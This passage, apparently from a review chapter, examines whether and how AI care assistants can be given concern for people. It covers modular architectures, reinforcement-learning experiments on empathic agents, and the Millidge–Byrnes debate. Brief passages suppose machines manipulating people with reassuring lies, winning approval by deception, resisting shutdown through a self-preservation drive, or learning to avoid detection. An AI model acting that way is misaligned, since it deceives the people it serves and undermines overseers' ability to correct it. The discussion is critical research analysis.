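Even a good guess can lead to a bad decision if it is the only one the system passes on. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the man is only tired and a 30 per cent chance that he is injured. Leaving him would lower his wellbeing by 100 points if he is injured and by nothing if he is tired, so the expected loss is 30 points. Asking him to stand up would annoy him, a loss of 2 points, but would reveal any injury. A system that passes on both possibilities will therefore ask, but it would leave if it passed on only the more likely one.

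A builder could reduce the problem by giving later components the probabilities and the original evidence, and letting them send a case back. The moral agent could then ask whether anyone had seen him walk. This would make the components less separate, but the assistant would be more likely to find the fracture.

### Testing the parts and protecting the predictor

Separation would make this failure easier to repair. An engineer reading the record of the visit would see that no guess mentioned pain, and could add a camera or improve the first agent without changing the others. If a single network had produced the reply directly from the man's words, the engineer would know only that it had left an injured man in his chair. This advantage is greatest in systems like MetaMind, whose components exchange readable sentences. Components inside a network exchange long lists of numbers, which are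 harder to check.

A component's test can also measure the wrong thing. Hewson's prediction heads learn from how well they predict text. If the old man always says "I'm fine" when he is hurt, the heads can predict his words perfectly without representing his pain. Hewson notes that people's thoughts are hidden and that their observable actions would have to serve as evidence. For him, the most useful evidence might be how he walks or what a scan later shows.

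The other main benefit is protection from predictions biased by reward. A network that reads faces might otherwise learn to output "no pain" because that earns reward. Hewson trains his prediction heads only on prediction error, and says the prediction module "always gives an impartial prediction".

That claim is too strong even for his own design. The perception heads and all the weights outside the heads learn from reward as well as error. If the behaviour heads get more reward when the network ignores signs of pain, those shared weights may stop passing the signs on. The prediction heads would still be impartial, but their input would lack those signs. Completely separate weights would prevent this, but would require training two networks to process the same conversation.

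Even if a predictor never receives reward, its errors can mislead a planner that does. Suppose an assistant compares 100 possible remarks that would all help the man equally, and its predictions of their effects have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The remark with the highest prediction will seem about 2.5 points better than it is, because picking the highest prediction tends to pick a large overestimate. This overestimate grows as the planner considers more options.

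Some researchers train theory of mind by the results it produces. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, used scenarios such as two friends camping in the cold with one blanket. Their model wrote guesses about the speakers' mental states and a remark to go with each guess, then simulated up to four more turns of conversation. The researchers kept the guesses and remarks that led to the best outcomes for both speakers' goals, and trained the model on them. They did not check whether the guesses were accurate.

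This worked well by their measures. On the harder scenarios, training raised the score of a model with eight billion weights for achieving goals from 4.80 to 5.68 out of 10, and its score for the effect on the relationship, which runs from −5 to 5, from −0.52 to 1.27. The untrained model in this comparison also wrote down mental states before speaking. Another language model did the scoring, so these are not judgements by the people involved. Still, a predictor trained only for accuracy may learn details that make no difference to anyone, and training on results avoids that. But training on results can also reward a false belief about someone if the belief is useful. For example, an assistant that assumes every client is frightened may be gentle and popular without knowing which clients are frightened.

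### When the predictor serves another motive

A component that accurately predicts how the old man will react would also help someone who wanted to frighten him into buying a stairlift. The more cleanly a builder separates the predictor from the motive, the easier it is to keep the predictor and replace the motive. Hewson concedes that a model that can simulate other people's thoughts could manipulate them. He replies that empathy requires the same ability and that people can address the danger collectively, but the hope of collective action is a weak safeguard.

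A better reply is that separation doesn't create this danger. Any assistant that can help the man needs information about his fears, and even if the assistant is a single network, someone who can retrain it can use that information against him. Separation makes this misuse easier, but it also lets a builder control the predictor more tightly than the rest of the system. For example, the predictor could report whether he is in pain but not what would make him sign a contract. This limit would not stop a planner that can test many sentences on the predictor to find one that works.

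Manipulation doesn't require a bad motive either. An assistant that wants the man to be happy may tell him a reassuring lie because it predicts that the lie would help. Hwang and colleagues' training method counted both speakers' goals, which should discourage exploitation but would not rule out a lie that satisfied both. To prevent such lies, a builder has to restrict the means the assistant may use as well as give it a good aim.

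### A motive that someone can remove or outweigh

If concern is a separate component, a company can remove it to save money or because it makes the assistant spend too long with each client. The assistant would still understand people and speak politely, so clients might not notice the change.

Leaving the component in place but giving it less weight is even easier. Suppose an assistant rates the man's suffering from 0 to 10, adds 0.1 points for every minute it falls behind schedule, and chooses the action with the lower total. If it leaves now, his suffering stays at 8, so the total is 8. If it stays for half an hour, his suffering falls to 3 and the delay adds 3, for a total of 6, so it stays. If a manager doubles the weight on delay, the total for staying rises to 9 and the assistant leaves, although the component for concern has worked correctly both times.

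LeCun proposes building in the drives so that learning cannot change them. This might stop the machine from gradually losing its concern, but it would not stop the owner from editing the drives. In his 2022 design, the configurator can also change the weights on the drives, so other drives can still outweigh a fixed one. Fixing a drive also does not protect the information it depends on. If the world model mistakenly estimates that a suffering man is comfortable, an unchangeable aversion to his suffering will give the machine no reason to help him.

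Defenders of separate components can point out that an integrated system can lose its concern too. Further training on company schedules might wear it away without anyone deciding to remove it. With a separate component, an inspector could check that it is present, what weight it has and whether it responds to known cases of suffering. The risk that someone will remove the component is therefore more a reason for outside checks than for mixing it in with everything else. However, a component may have less effect than its label suggests, or a different one. Researchers have used ablation to check for this in simple reinforcement-learning agents.

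### Which component has the last word

Suppose the component for concern favours calling an ambulance, the moral component favours respecting the man's refusal, and a rule about obeying humans favours doing what his daughter asked. The system needs some way to choose between these actions. Fodor's question about what decides which module gets which input also applies here, and it is more serious because the answer determines who gets hurt.

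Every design contains an arbiter, even if its designers don't call it one. In Hewson's design, it is an objective that adds up everyone's rewards. In LeCun's, the configurator sets the weights, so much of the machine's morality may depend on it. His two main guardrails, empathy and submission, can also conflict, since empathy may favour staying with a man when submission requires the assistant to leave him. In MetaMind, the order of the agents partly decides such conflicts, because the response agent receives only the interpretation that the moral agent has approved. The routers of AlKhamissi and colleagues learned to choose the expert that best predicts the next piece of text, which doesn't show whose claim should prevail.

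*ZenGen* (2026) leaves a language model unchanged and adds an explicit arbiter, a controller that determines when the model receives notes on people's mental states, information about social norms, advice on procedure, or lessons from earlier cases. The full system improved on the plain model in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test. It did at least as well as every alternative in only eight, so access to more components was not always best. The controller only selects the information the model receives, and the model still has to determine how to use it.

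A more fundamental objection is that an arbiter must understand what the man feels, how much it matters and what he has a right to refuse if it is to settle hard cases well. It would then need most of the capacities that the builder had assigned to other components, and those components would do little more than supply it with information.

One reply is that many cases don't need such a capable arbiter. A builder can give some components a veto, for example by leaving forced treatment off the list of permitted actions, and use concern to choose among the remaining options. When components disagree strongly, the assistant can pause and ask the man a question or call a human supervisor. Too many vetoes would leave the assistant unable to do anything, but a pause does little harm if the man is only sitting in his chair. However, disagreement can warn of a mistake only if the components can be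 wrong independently. If they all rely on the same mistaken report that he is comfortable, they will agree and the assistant will leave.

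## What happened when components were removed from artificial agents

When Zhang and colleagues removed stages from MetaMind, the underlying language model could still perform much of their function. Simpler agents avoid this problem because they start with no information about other people and learn only from what happens in a small grid or a game with two possible moves. If researchers leave out a component of such an agent, they can be fairly sure that nothing else performs its function.

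### Seeing hunger and being affected by it

The simplest experiment in Yoshida and Man (2025), *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, is based on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the holder, has food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent is either fed or hungry, and a fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it gets food. The holder can eat, which leaves it fed, or pass the food, which leaves the partner fed. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the game ends for both.

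The holder's reward depends on its drive, a number that measures how far its body is from its set point. It earns reward when the drive falls. Yoshida and Man trained holders in four conditions:

- With no empathy, the holder senses only its own hunger, and only its own hunger affects its drive.
- With seeing alone, it also receives the partner's state as an input, but the partner's hunger doesn't affect its drive.
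- With coupling alone, the partner's hunger adds to its drive, but it doesn't receive the partner's state as an input.
- With both, it receives the partner's state and the partner's hunger adds to its drive.

In the coupled conditions, the drive is

D = D(self) + w × D(partner)

with w set to 0.5, so the partner's hunger counts half as much as the holder's own.

Agents that held the food but lacked empathy rarely passed it, and seeing their partner's state made little difference. Agents whose own state was coupled to their partner's learned to keep both fed. Those that could not see the partner's state passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it, while those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

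Yoshida and Man call seeing "cognitive empathy" and coupling "affective empathy". Seeing is at most a very small part of theory of mind here, because the simulation gives the holder the partner's state, so the holder has nothing to infer. Coupling could just as well model empathic concern, since it only makes the partner's condition matter to the holder. It could also model personal distress. The holder cannot leave its partner, so the experiment has no equivalent of Batson's easy-escape condition, which would help distinguish concern from distress.

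### Why seeing alone could not have worked

The drive is 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. Suppose the holder is fed and the partner is hungry.

If the holder eats, it stays fed and the partner stays hungry, so the holder's drive is 0.05 + 3.00w. If it passes the food, the partner is fed, but the holder has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry. The holder's own part of the drive then averages 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35, and the total is about 0.35 + 0.05w. Passing gives the lower drive only if w is greater than about 0.10.

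With w at 0.5, eating leads to a drive of 1.55 and passing to one of 0.37, so the holder should pass. If the partner is already fed, passing is better only if w is greater than 1, so the holder should eat. Coupling therefore gives the holder a reason to help, and seeing the partner's state lets it judge when helping is worth the risk. This calculation covers only one step, while a trained holder also takes account of later ones, but it fits what the agents learned.

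Without coupling, w is zero, so eating leads to a drive of 0.05 and passing to one of 0.35, whatever the partner's state. Yoshida and Man (2024) point out in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* that eating is always best for an agent holding food if it regulates only its own hunger. Such an agent would keep the food even if it could see its partner starving and had learned its task perfectly.

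The partner's death also ends the game for the holder, but this gives a selfish holder little reason to share. The holder earns reward only when its drive falls, so once it is fed, it gains almost nothing by playing longer.

The design made it almost inevitable that seeing alone would fail, because nothing in the training rewarded the partner's welfare. The failure therefore doesn't show that understanding never leads to concern, but it does tell builders what to expect from better perception alone. If a care assistant's reward depends only on keeping to its schedule, a better pain detector will help the person in its care only when their pain affects the schedule.

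Coupling was less certain to succeed, because an agent may never discover a behaviour that its reward favours, especially if the behaviour takes many steps.

### Carrying food and reading expressions

Yoshida and Man made helping harder by using a grid of five squares in a row. The food was at one end and the partner at the other, so the agent passing food had to fetch it and carry it across first. Each agent's energy had a set point of 0, fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 when the agent ate. The game ended if either agent's energy went above 1 or below −1.

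In one version, the holder could not observe the partner's energy directly. Each agent had an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network produced from its energy. The holder trained another network, a decoder, to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the partner's expression. This is a simple form of theory of mind. This design also let Yoshida and Man leave the decoder untrained while keeping the coupling.

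| Average steps survived | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling alone | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and seeing the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and seeing the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that begins at its set point and never eats will reach −1 after about 333 steps. Holders that could only see did little better than that, so they were presumably letting their partners starve. Coupling increased survival about sixfold. The benefit of adding sight to coupling is less certain, because results varied widely across the 20 runs in each condition and the margins of error overlap.

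Holders with an untrained decoder were coupled to a more or less arbitrary function of the partner's expression, yet their partners lived much longer than those of uncoupled holders. Yoshida and Man did not expect this. It did not happen in the simpler food game, and they suspect it is related to energy being a continuous quantity in the grid. Perhaps even an untrained network tends to produce larger numbers when the partner's energy is further from its set point. A rough signal of need was apparently enough for some help, and an accurate one led to more.

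The decoder's task was also unusually easy, because both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way and neither could hide its hunger. If the old man's face worked like the partner's, the assistant could tell that his hip hurt just by looking at him.

### When rescue requires a detour

An agent with no component for concern can still help if helping happens to suit its own task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example. Its task is based on a Chinese story in which a boy called Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

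The agent moves around a grid, earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can smash vats next to it. In some layouts a person is stuck in a vat, but the agent gets no reward for rescuing them and no penalty for smashing an empty vat.

Tong and colleagues added two terms to the reward, an empathy term and a penalty for damage. Both depend on how much the agent could achieve from a given situation. The agent makes up 30 sets of random rewards and learns from its own experience how much it could collect under each. The empathy term applies these estimates to the other person:

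R(empathy) = average of [Qᵢ(other, a) − Qᵢ(other, nothing)]

Here Qᵢ is the estimated value of the other person's situation under the i-th set of rewards, a is the agent's action, and "nothing" means the agent stays still. Being stuck in a vat is bad under most sets of rewards because the person can't go anywhere else, so smashing an occupied vat earns a high score. The damage penalty applies the same estimates to the agent's own situation and counts only losses.

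They then trained agents with different combinations of terms:

| Percentage of episodes or vats | Task reward only | With damage penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person rescued, vat on the shortest path | 98.7 | 0.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Person rescued, detour needed | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Empty vats left intact, vat on the shortest path | 3.8 | 99.5 | 0.7 | 99.2 |

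When a person was on the shortest path, the agent with only the task reward rescued someone in nearly every episode, but only because it was clearing its way to the goal. It never made a detour to help. An observer who saw only this layout might conclude that the agent was an altruist. In another layout, it smashed about half the vats but rescued someone in only 0.3 per cent of episodes, so it must mostly have broken an empty vat to get past and left the occupied one alone.

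The same problem affects tests of more capable systems, including the assistant whose employer runs audits of falls. To find out why it phones a doctor, its builders would need to test it when helping would make it late and the call would earn it no credit in an audit.

Removing the two added terms one at a time also produces something like a double dissociation. Without the empathy term, the agent spares empty vats but leaves people in occupied ones. Without the damage penalty, it rescues people but smashes empty vats to take a short cut. But both terms use the same 30 sets of estimates, so damaging them would probably impair both behaviours. As Davies warned about brain damage, a dissociation between two abilities does not show that they have nothing in common.

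Removing the empathy term removes both the estimate of what is good for the other person and the motive to bring it about, so the experiment can't show which of these the rescue depended on. Yoshida and Man could separate these functions better because they could impair the decoder while leaving the coupling in place. Tong and colleagues call their method theory of mind, but their agent can see exactly where the other person is and never infers what that person believes or wants.

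### Learning from one's own time in the vat

The agent learned that vats are bad places by walking into them and getting stuck until the episode ended. It had many chances to learn this because it acted at random for the first 500 of its 10,000 training episodes. An agent that could never get stuck could not have learned from experience that being stuck is bad. Training one would be a useful further test.

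An agent can learn about another individual from its own experience only if the two are similar enough. Empathic DQN, a 2019 design by Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, makes a stronger assumption. As Tong and colleagues describe it, the agent judges another's situation with the network it uses for its own task, as though the other had the same task. In their tests, it rescued people near its shortest path but did poorly when a rescue required a detour. It also smashed empty vats in its way.

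Using random rewards removes the assumption that everyone has the agent's goal, but not the assumption that everyone can do what the agent can do, so the same calculation would favour smashing the vat if it held a goldfish.

Some of the same researchers have tried to model the sharing of feelings more directly. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a model in which an observer picks up another agent's negative emotion. This affects a simulated release of dopamine, which motivates the observer to help. Their 2025 revision reports altruistic behaviour in a two-agent rescue task, multi-agent games and interactions between robots. They also tested dilemmas in which helping conflicted with the agent's own interests.

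Agents with more empathy were more altruistic. Zhao and colleagues point out that this agrees with psychological experiments on people. But the designers connected empathy to the motive to help, so the correlation mainly confirms that the connection works and is weak evidence that people's altruism arises in the same way.

### How much concern is enough

If concern is a number, a builder has to decide how large to make it. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) varied concern and prediction separately. They used active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects to produce preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty.

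Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Apart from a term for learning about the partner, the agent values an outcome at

(1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

where λ runs from 0 for a completely selfish agent to 1 for one that counts only its partner's points.

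The payoffs give a rough estimate of where cooperation should begin. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is greater than 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting 1, so λ only has to exceed 0.2.

The simulations gave similar results. When two agents had the same λ and could learn about each other, both cooperated in about 20 per cent of rounds at a λ of 0.3, 53 per cent at 0.4, 83 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.7. The researchers calculated that mutual cooperation between simpler agents, which did not learn about their partners, rises fastest at a λ of 0.451.

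These thresholds depend on the game. A λ of 0.4 means that the partner's points count two-thirds as much as the agent's own. In Yoshida and Man's food game, a weight of one-tenth was enough because the holder lost so little by passing food. A builder therefore can't set the right amount of concern in a care assistant by copying the weight from one of these experiments.

Albarracin and colleagues also compared selfish agents that could not learn about their partners, selfish agents that could, and caring agents (λ = 0.6) that could. Pairs of selfish agents almost never cooperated, whether or not they could learn. In pairs of caring agents, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. As in the food game, the design partly explains this, since defecting always earns a selfish player more in a single round.

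Prediction increased cooperation more in agents that were more altruistic, as measured by λ. Against a partner with a λ of 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 47 to 53 per cent for an agent with a λ of 0.4, but made almost no difference for one with a λ of 0.2. Planning ahead could have a much larger effect. Against a partner that always copied their previous move, agents with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds if they considered only the current round, and in 95 per cent if they also considered the next one. Between two similar agents, planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation, because cooperating now did little to make the other agent cooperate later. So the effect of each component depends on the others, even though they are separate in the design.

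### A caring agent that others can exploit

Caring about a selfish partner lowered an agent's score. An agent with a λ of 0.6 cooperated in nearly every round while its selfish partner defected, and it scored about 5 points less per round than the partner. In another test, against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway.

Cooperating with a defector was the right choice by the agent's own standards. With a λ of 0.6, cooperating with a defector is worth 0.6 × 5, or 3, and defecting is worth only 1, so predicting the partner's defection more accurately would not change the agent's choice. The agent gives up one point so that its partner can have four more, which may be what an altruist would do.

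It is less attractive in an assistant with several clients, because a client who complained loudly could take up the others' time. The prisoner's dilemma cannot show how an agent would handle that, since it has only two players and no third party with competing claims.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest adjusting λ to the partner's behavior. This would protect the agent from exploitation, but it might also make an assistant care less about difficult people. The old man lies to his assistant and refuses its recommendations, so a rule designed for dealing with selfish game players might make the assistant stop caring about him.

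### Concern in training and in the finished agent

In the experiments by Yoshida and Man and by Tong and colleagues, the component that makes another agent's condition matter is part of the reward. The reward shapes the agent during training, but the finished agent doesn't need it to choose an action. If someone deleted this component after training, the agent holding the food would keep passing it until further training changed its habits. Someone inspecting the finished network might find nothing corresponding to w.

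In Albarracin and colleagues' agents, by contrast, concern for others is a separate part of the running system. The agents use λ, which controls that concern, every time they choose an action, so setting it to zero would make them selfish at once.

The two designs would probably also respond differently to new situations. An agent that calculates how each action would affect its partner can help in ways it has never tried, if its predictions are good. A holder that has learned only when to pass food may fail to help a partner that needs water. It might still generalize, since networks often learn more than the exact behaviour that earned reward, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

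All these experiments left out a component or changed its strength before running or training the agent. None removed a learned component from a trained network and then tested what the network could still do. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what helpful behaviour requires in training than about how a trained network is organized.

### Whether a machine needs something to lose

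Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that a machine needs to be vulnerable itself, and that adding a number for another's welfare is not enough. In their view, a machine that predicts people's feelings and gives sympathetic answers but has nothing at stake resembles a sociopath who has learned what to say.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of these researchers, explains the idea in Crable's article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* He thinks an empathic machine must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed giving machines internal variables that represent their health or integrity. The machines would try to keep these variables in balance, which harmful actions would upset and good ones would restore. Jonas Kaplan, another of the researchers, adds that rules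 written in advance will not cover everything, because nobody can foresee every decision a flexible machine will make.

This proposal has a clear advantage over a list of rules, because a machine that is worse off whenever someone gets hurt has a reason to prevent injuries its designers never thought of. But making the machine vulnerable doesn't determine which actions are harmful, so the designers still have to decide that. If the machine's health falls when the old man protests, it will leave him in his chair, but if its health falls when his hip gets worse, it may have him carried out.

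Yoshida and Man's results are also evidence against the idea that vulnerability is enough to make an agent help others. All their holders had bodies that could starve, including those that let their partners starve. Coupling determined whether they helped. In another version of the experiment, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Although each agent might therefore need the other's help later, uncoupled agents still did not learn to help.

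Vulnerability also does not seem necessary for helpful behaviour. Albarracin and colleagues' agents have no bodies and cannot die, yet they cooperate if λ is high enough. If these agents do not really care because someone else chose λ, then Yoshida and Man's coupled agents do not care either, because Yoshida and Man chose w.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain how care could arise without someone adding a number for it. Their agents would be part of the world they act in, so damage could affect how they sense, decide and move. They would also be mortal, meaning they could enter a state from which they could not recover. To stay out of such states for as long as possible, an agent should preserve its empowerment, roughly the range of future states it can bring about. Other agents can share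 resources and information, so an agent can increase its own options by keeping them able to act. It might also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

This is a proposal for future experiments, and the researchers claim only that care can arise in this way. Their argument is plausible for partners who depend on each other, but much less convincing for the people who need care most. The old man has little to offer a machine that seeks more options, and he is not a reliable partner, since he denies being in pain. If the machine helps him only because he is useful, it is not altruistic in Batson's sense, and it will lose its reason to help when he stops being useful.

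Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that once the machine treats the man as part of itself, it no longer evaluates his usefulness. But in their account, what the machine includes in its self depends partly on how well others coordinate with it, so it might exclude someone who became confused or uncooperative.

A machine that tries to survive is also harder to control, because it could have a reason to resist being switched off. The 2025 article acknowledges that its agents would have a drive for self-preservation. Crable notes that threatening an AI system with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection. A mortal machine would constantly face something like this threat.

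The care assistant's own needs could also compete with the man's. In the food game, suppose both agents are hungry and w is 0.5. The drive is 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55 if the holder eats, and 3.00 + 0.025 = 3.025 if it passes the food, so it eats. That may be reasonable for a starving monkey, but a builder has little reason to give a care assistant a hunger that will sometimes outweigh a client's pain.

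The strongest argument for making a machine vulnerable may be that vulnerability helps it learn what is bad for others. Tong and colleagues' agent learned about vats by getting stuck in one, and Yoshida and Man's holder learned to read hunger from its own expressions. In both cases, the agent's experience supplied information, and a separate term in the reward made that information affect its behavior. People can give a machine similar information by telling it what hurts them, without making it vulnerable.

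### What small worlds leave out

The most general result is that agents trained on a reward that ignores someone's welfare help that person only when doing so increases their own reward. This follows from how reinforcement learning works, so it should also hold for larger systems that learn entirely from reward. Language models are harder to predict because they first learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe caring for each other.

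The experiments also consistently show that adding another's condition to what an agent pursues can be enough to make it help, even at a loss to itself. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiments all tested nearly the same thing. The coupling, the empathy term and λ are each a number that makes another agent's condition count. Albarracin and colleagues say they do not model the sharing of feelings. So none of these results shows that a machine needs affective empathy as distinct from empathic concern.

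Small test environments can also hide differences that would matter elsewhere. Albarracin and colleagues made their counterpart to λ negative, so that agents gained when their partners lost. In the prisoner's dilemma, these spiteful agents behaved almost exactly like selfish ones, because both defected. The behavior of an indifferent care assistant and a malicious one would differ much more.

The way to help is obvious in all these worlds. A hungry partner needs food, and a person in a vat needs to get out. None of the partners hides a need, refuses help or asks for something harmful, so the agents can do well without much theory of mind, wellbeing reasoning or moral reasoning. The results therefore provide little evidence about how these capacities would work together in a case like the old man's.

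They also leave open whether coupling would still produce help if the agent could earn the same reward more easily. Yoshida and Man's holder with a decoder responds to the partner's expression, which it can improve only by feeding the partner. An assistant coupled to the old man's face could make him comfortable, but it could also persuade him to smile or avoid looking at him. Researchers could test this in the grid by giving the holder a screen to put in front of its partner. If the holder learned to use the screen and let the partner starve, the coupling would have produced something closer to personal distress than to concern.

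## Whether understanding others would produce concern without a separate mechanism

Yoshida and Man's agents fed their partners only after the designers made a partner's hunger matter to the agents. A more capable learner might not need that step if concern for others follows from the way it learns about itself. In that case, a builder could give a care assistant good perception and a good learning method, and expect it to develop some concern for the old man.

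### Millidge's argument

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), an essay published by the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge argues that empathy arises in any animal or machine that learns in a certain way. In his view, it did not have to evolve as a special module for its social benefits, though evolution later strengthened it in some situations and weakened it in others.

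A brain takes in an enormous amount of information and learns from it to predict what will happen next. Its rewards are far simpler. For example, sugar tastes good and burns hurt. An animal can't try every situation to see how rewarding it is, so it has to learn a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a situation will be from the brain's internal representation of it. The animal also needs these estimates to plan, because planning means comparing situations that haven't happened.

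Millidge thinks an efficient brain will use much of the same representation for "I have broken my hip" and "he has broken his hip", because with completely separate representations it would have to learn about broken hips twice, using at least twice the storage and twice the data. A reward model that has learned to rate the first as bad will then tend to rate the second as bad too. An animal with such a reward model will want to prevent another's injury, even though only its own injuries have ever hurt it.

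Suppose a simple reward model adds two weights, one for pain in anyone and one for the learner's own pain, and both start at zero. The learner burns its hand and receives a reward of −10. Both weights apply, so a standard learning rule changes them equally, and each becomes −5. When the learner sees someone else burn a hand, only the weight for pain in anyone applies, so the model predicts a reward of −5. The learner now has a reason to prevent other people's burns, about half as strong as its reason to prevent its own.

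Millidge infers that empathy should vary by degree and be stronger towards those who resemble us. He cites evidence that people empathize more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. Batson's results fit this prediction less well, since his readers felt more concern for a puppy than for a student they rated as more like themselves. Millidge also cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. A separate evolved mechanism for concern would explain the rats' behavior equally well.

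On Millidge's account, concern for others comes from the reward model's mistakes, so understanding other minds may not be enough to produce it. Theory of mind should appear in any sufficiently powerful system that learns to predict the world, because people's beliefs and wishes are very useful for predicting what they will do. But an agent that could look up the exact value of every situation, instead of estimating it from experience, might simulate a person perfectly and feel nothing about hurting them.

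Whether an AI system would make the same mistakes depends on how similarly it represents human states and its own. Millidge is hopeful because developers train these systems on human writing, but he notes that a program spread across a data centre has little in common with a human body. He thinks larger models might empathize more widely, or might draw finer distinctions and empathize less.

### Byrnes's reply

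The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that a competent learner would soon correct the mistake. In his example, a child who loves tofu may at first be drawn to feta because it looks similar, but after one bite the child judges feta by its own taste. He argues that people likewise don't confuse eating tofu with watching a friend eat it, because only eating it relieves their hunger.

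In the example with two weights, the learner sees someone else's burn, expects −5 and receives nothing. If it keeps learning from both its own burns and other people's, the only weights that will predict both correctly are 0 for pain in anyone and −10 for its own pain. The learner can still recognize that the other person is in pain. Byrnes accepts that the brain still uses some of the same neurons to think about both people's pain, but he denies that this creates a lasting motive to help.

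He accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. But he doubts that such a brief effect could explain human empathy, which is strong enough to make some people submit to torture.

In the comments on the essay, a reader suggests that the correction might never come in a very social species, because a child is better off when the people around it are well. Byrnes replies that this would stop being true once the child could support itself. He adds that people readily drop other childhood lessons when their circumstances change. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a boy, but he started driving without hesitation once he was old enough.

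This reply is convincing for a learner that often sees other people get hurt without being harmed itself, but less so for a machine whose training has ended. If the training data contained few such cases, the weight on other people's pain might still be −5 when the machine is deployed. But its concern would depend on a gap in the data, and further training could remove that concern.

The reply also assumes that watching someone get burned is not itself unpleasant for the observer. If the expectation of pain makes the observer feel bad, and the brain counts that feeling as a punishment, the expectation will confirm itself. Byrnes allows for something like this when he says evolution may have produced a mechanism that stops the reward model from correcting itself. But anyone who relies on such a mechanism has to explain how it works, and empathy would then require a separate mechanism in addition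 to an understanding of others.

### Adding social drives

Byrnes thinks evolution built such mechanisms into people, and that a machine that learned as a brain does would need a designed equivalent. He focuses mostly on two drives. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant when other people feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. "Approval reward" makes it pleasant when other people think well of you. He believes approval reward can grow into pride in being honest or kind, even when nobody is watching, because people also care what someone they admire would think, even if that person is fictional.

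Either drive has to respond to thoughts about other people's feelings. A brain also learns its own way of representing those feelings, so either drive faces the same difficulty as LeCun's built-in empathy. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices and human movement, which help the brain identify which thoughts concern other people.

He expects several things to go wrong if engineers copy these drives into a powerful machine. The detectors might miss some people, leaving the machine as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. They might also respond to too many things, so that the machine diverts resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears.

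Sympathy reward alone could lead a machine to strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. Approval reward is supposed to prevent this, since people would be horrified. But a desire for approval may keep people honest partly because they might get caught, and a sufficiently powerful machine would not face that risk. It could also win approval by deception. Byrnes points out that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because other people react immediately to how someone seems.

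Even a machine that respected social norms might gradually change them until people accepted the drug. Byrnes considers both sides and concludes that this could happen but need not, since most people have both drives and do not drug their neighbours to make them happy. He doesn't know how strong each drive would have to be.

Hinton's call for maternal instincts is the best-known public appeal for building concern into AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that such instincts would keep AI caring about people after it became more intelligent than them. He said a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to build these instincts into AI.

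The comparison supports Byrnes more than Millidge if mothers care for their babies because of a mechanism that evolved for that purpose, and not just because they understand babies well. Millidge himself thinks parental care builds on general empathy with the help of hormones such as oxytocin. But a mother is an imperfect model for a care assistant. She rightly overrules a baby who objects to medical treatment, and an assistant with her instincts might have the old man carried to the ambulance against his will. Most mothers also put their own child well ahead of other people's, and an assistant that favored one client in this way would serve the others poorly.

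### Sotala's preference fulfilment hypothesis

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI safety, takes a position between Millidge's and Byrnes's. He notes that people often have to simulate each other. Two people who need to move a table will usually each take the nearer end without discussing it, because each can predict what the other would agree to. Sotala suggests that people need only a small addition to this ability to care about someone, which is to find it rewarding when the person they simulate gets what they want. He calls this preference fulfilment.

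One of Sotala's friends collected dolls. He had no interest in them, but he enjoyed the thought of her finding a new one because he could imagine her pleasure. If she had lost interest in dolls, he would have wanted to know. This example improves on the boy with the teddy bear, and on the simplest version of Millidge's account, because the helper responds to what the other person values even if he doesn't value it himself.

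An AI system has to predict what people want in order to follow instructions well. Sotala therefore thinks ordinary progress in AI may provide most of what kindness requires, so that only a small addition would be needed.

Byrnes objected that the small addition is the difficult part. A capable AI system will understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", and someone could likewise say that engineers need only add a component that makes the system value it. Even if engineers found the system's representation of other people's preferences, they would still not know what reward would make it act on those preferences.

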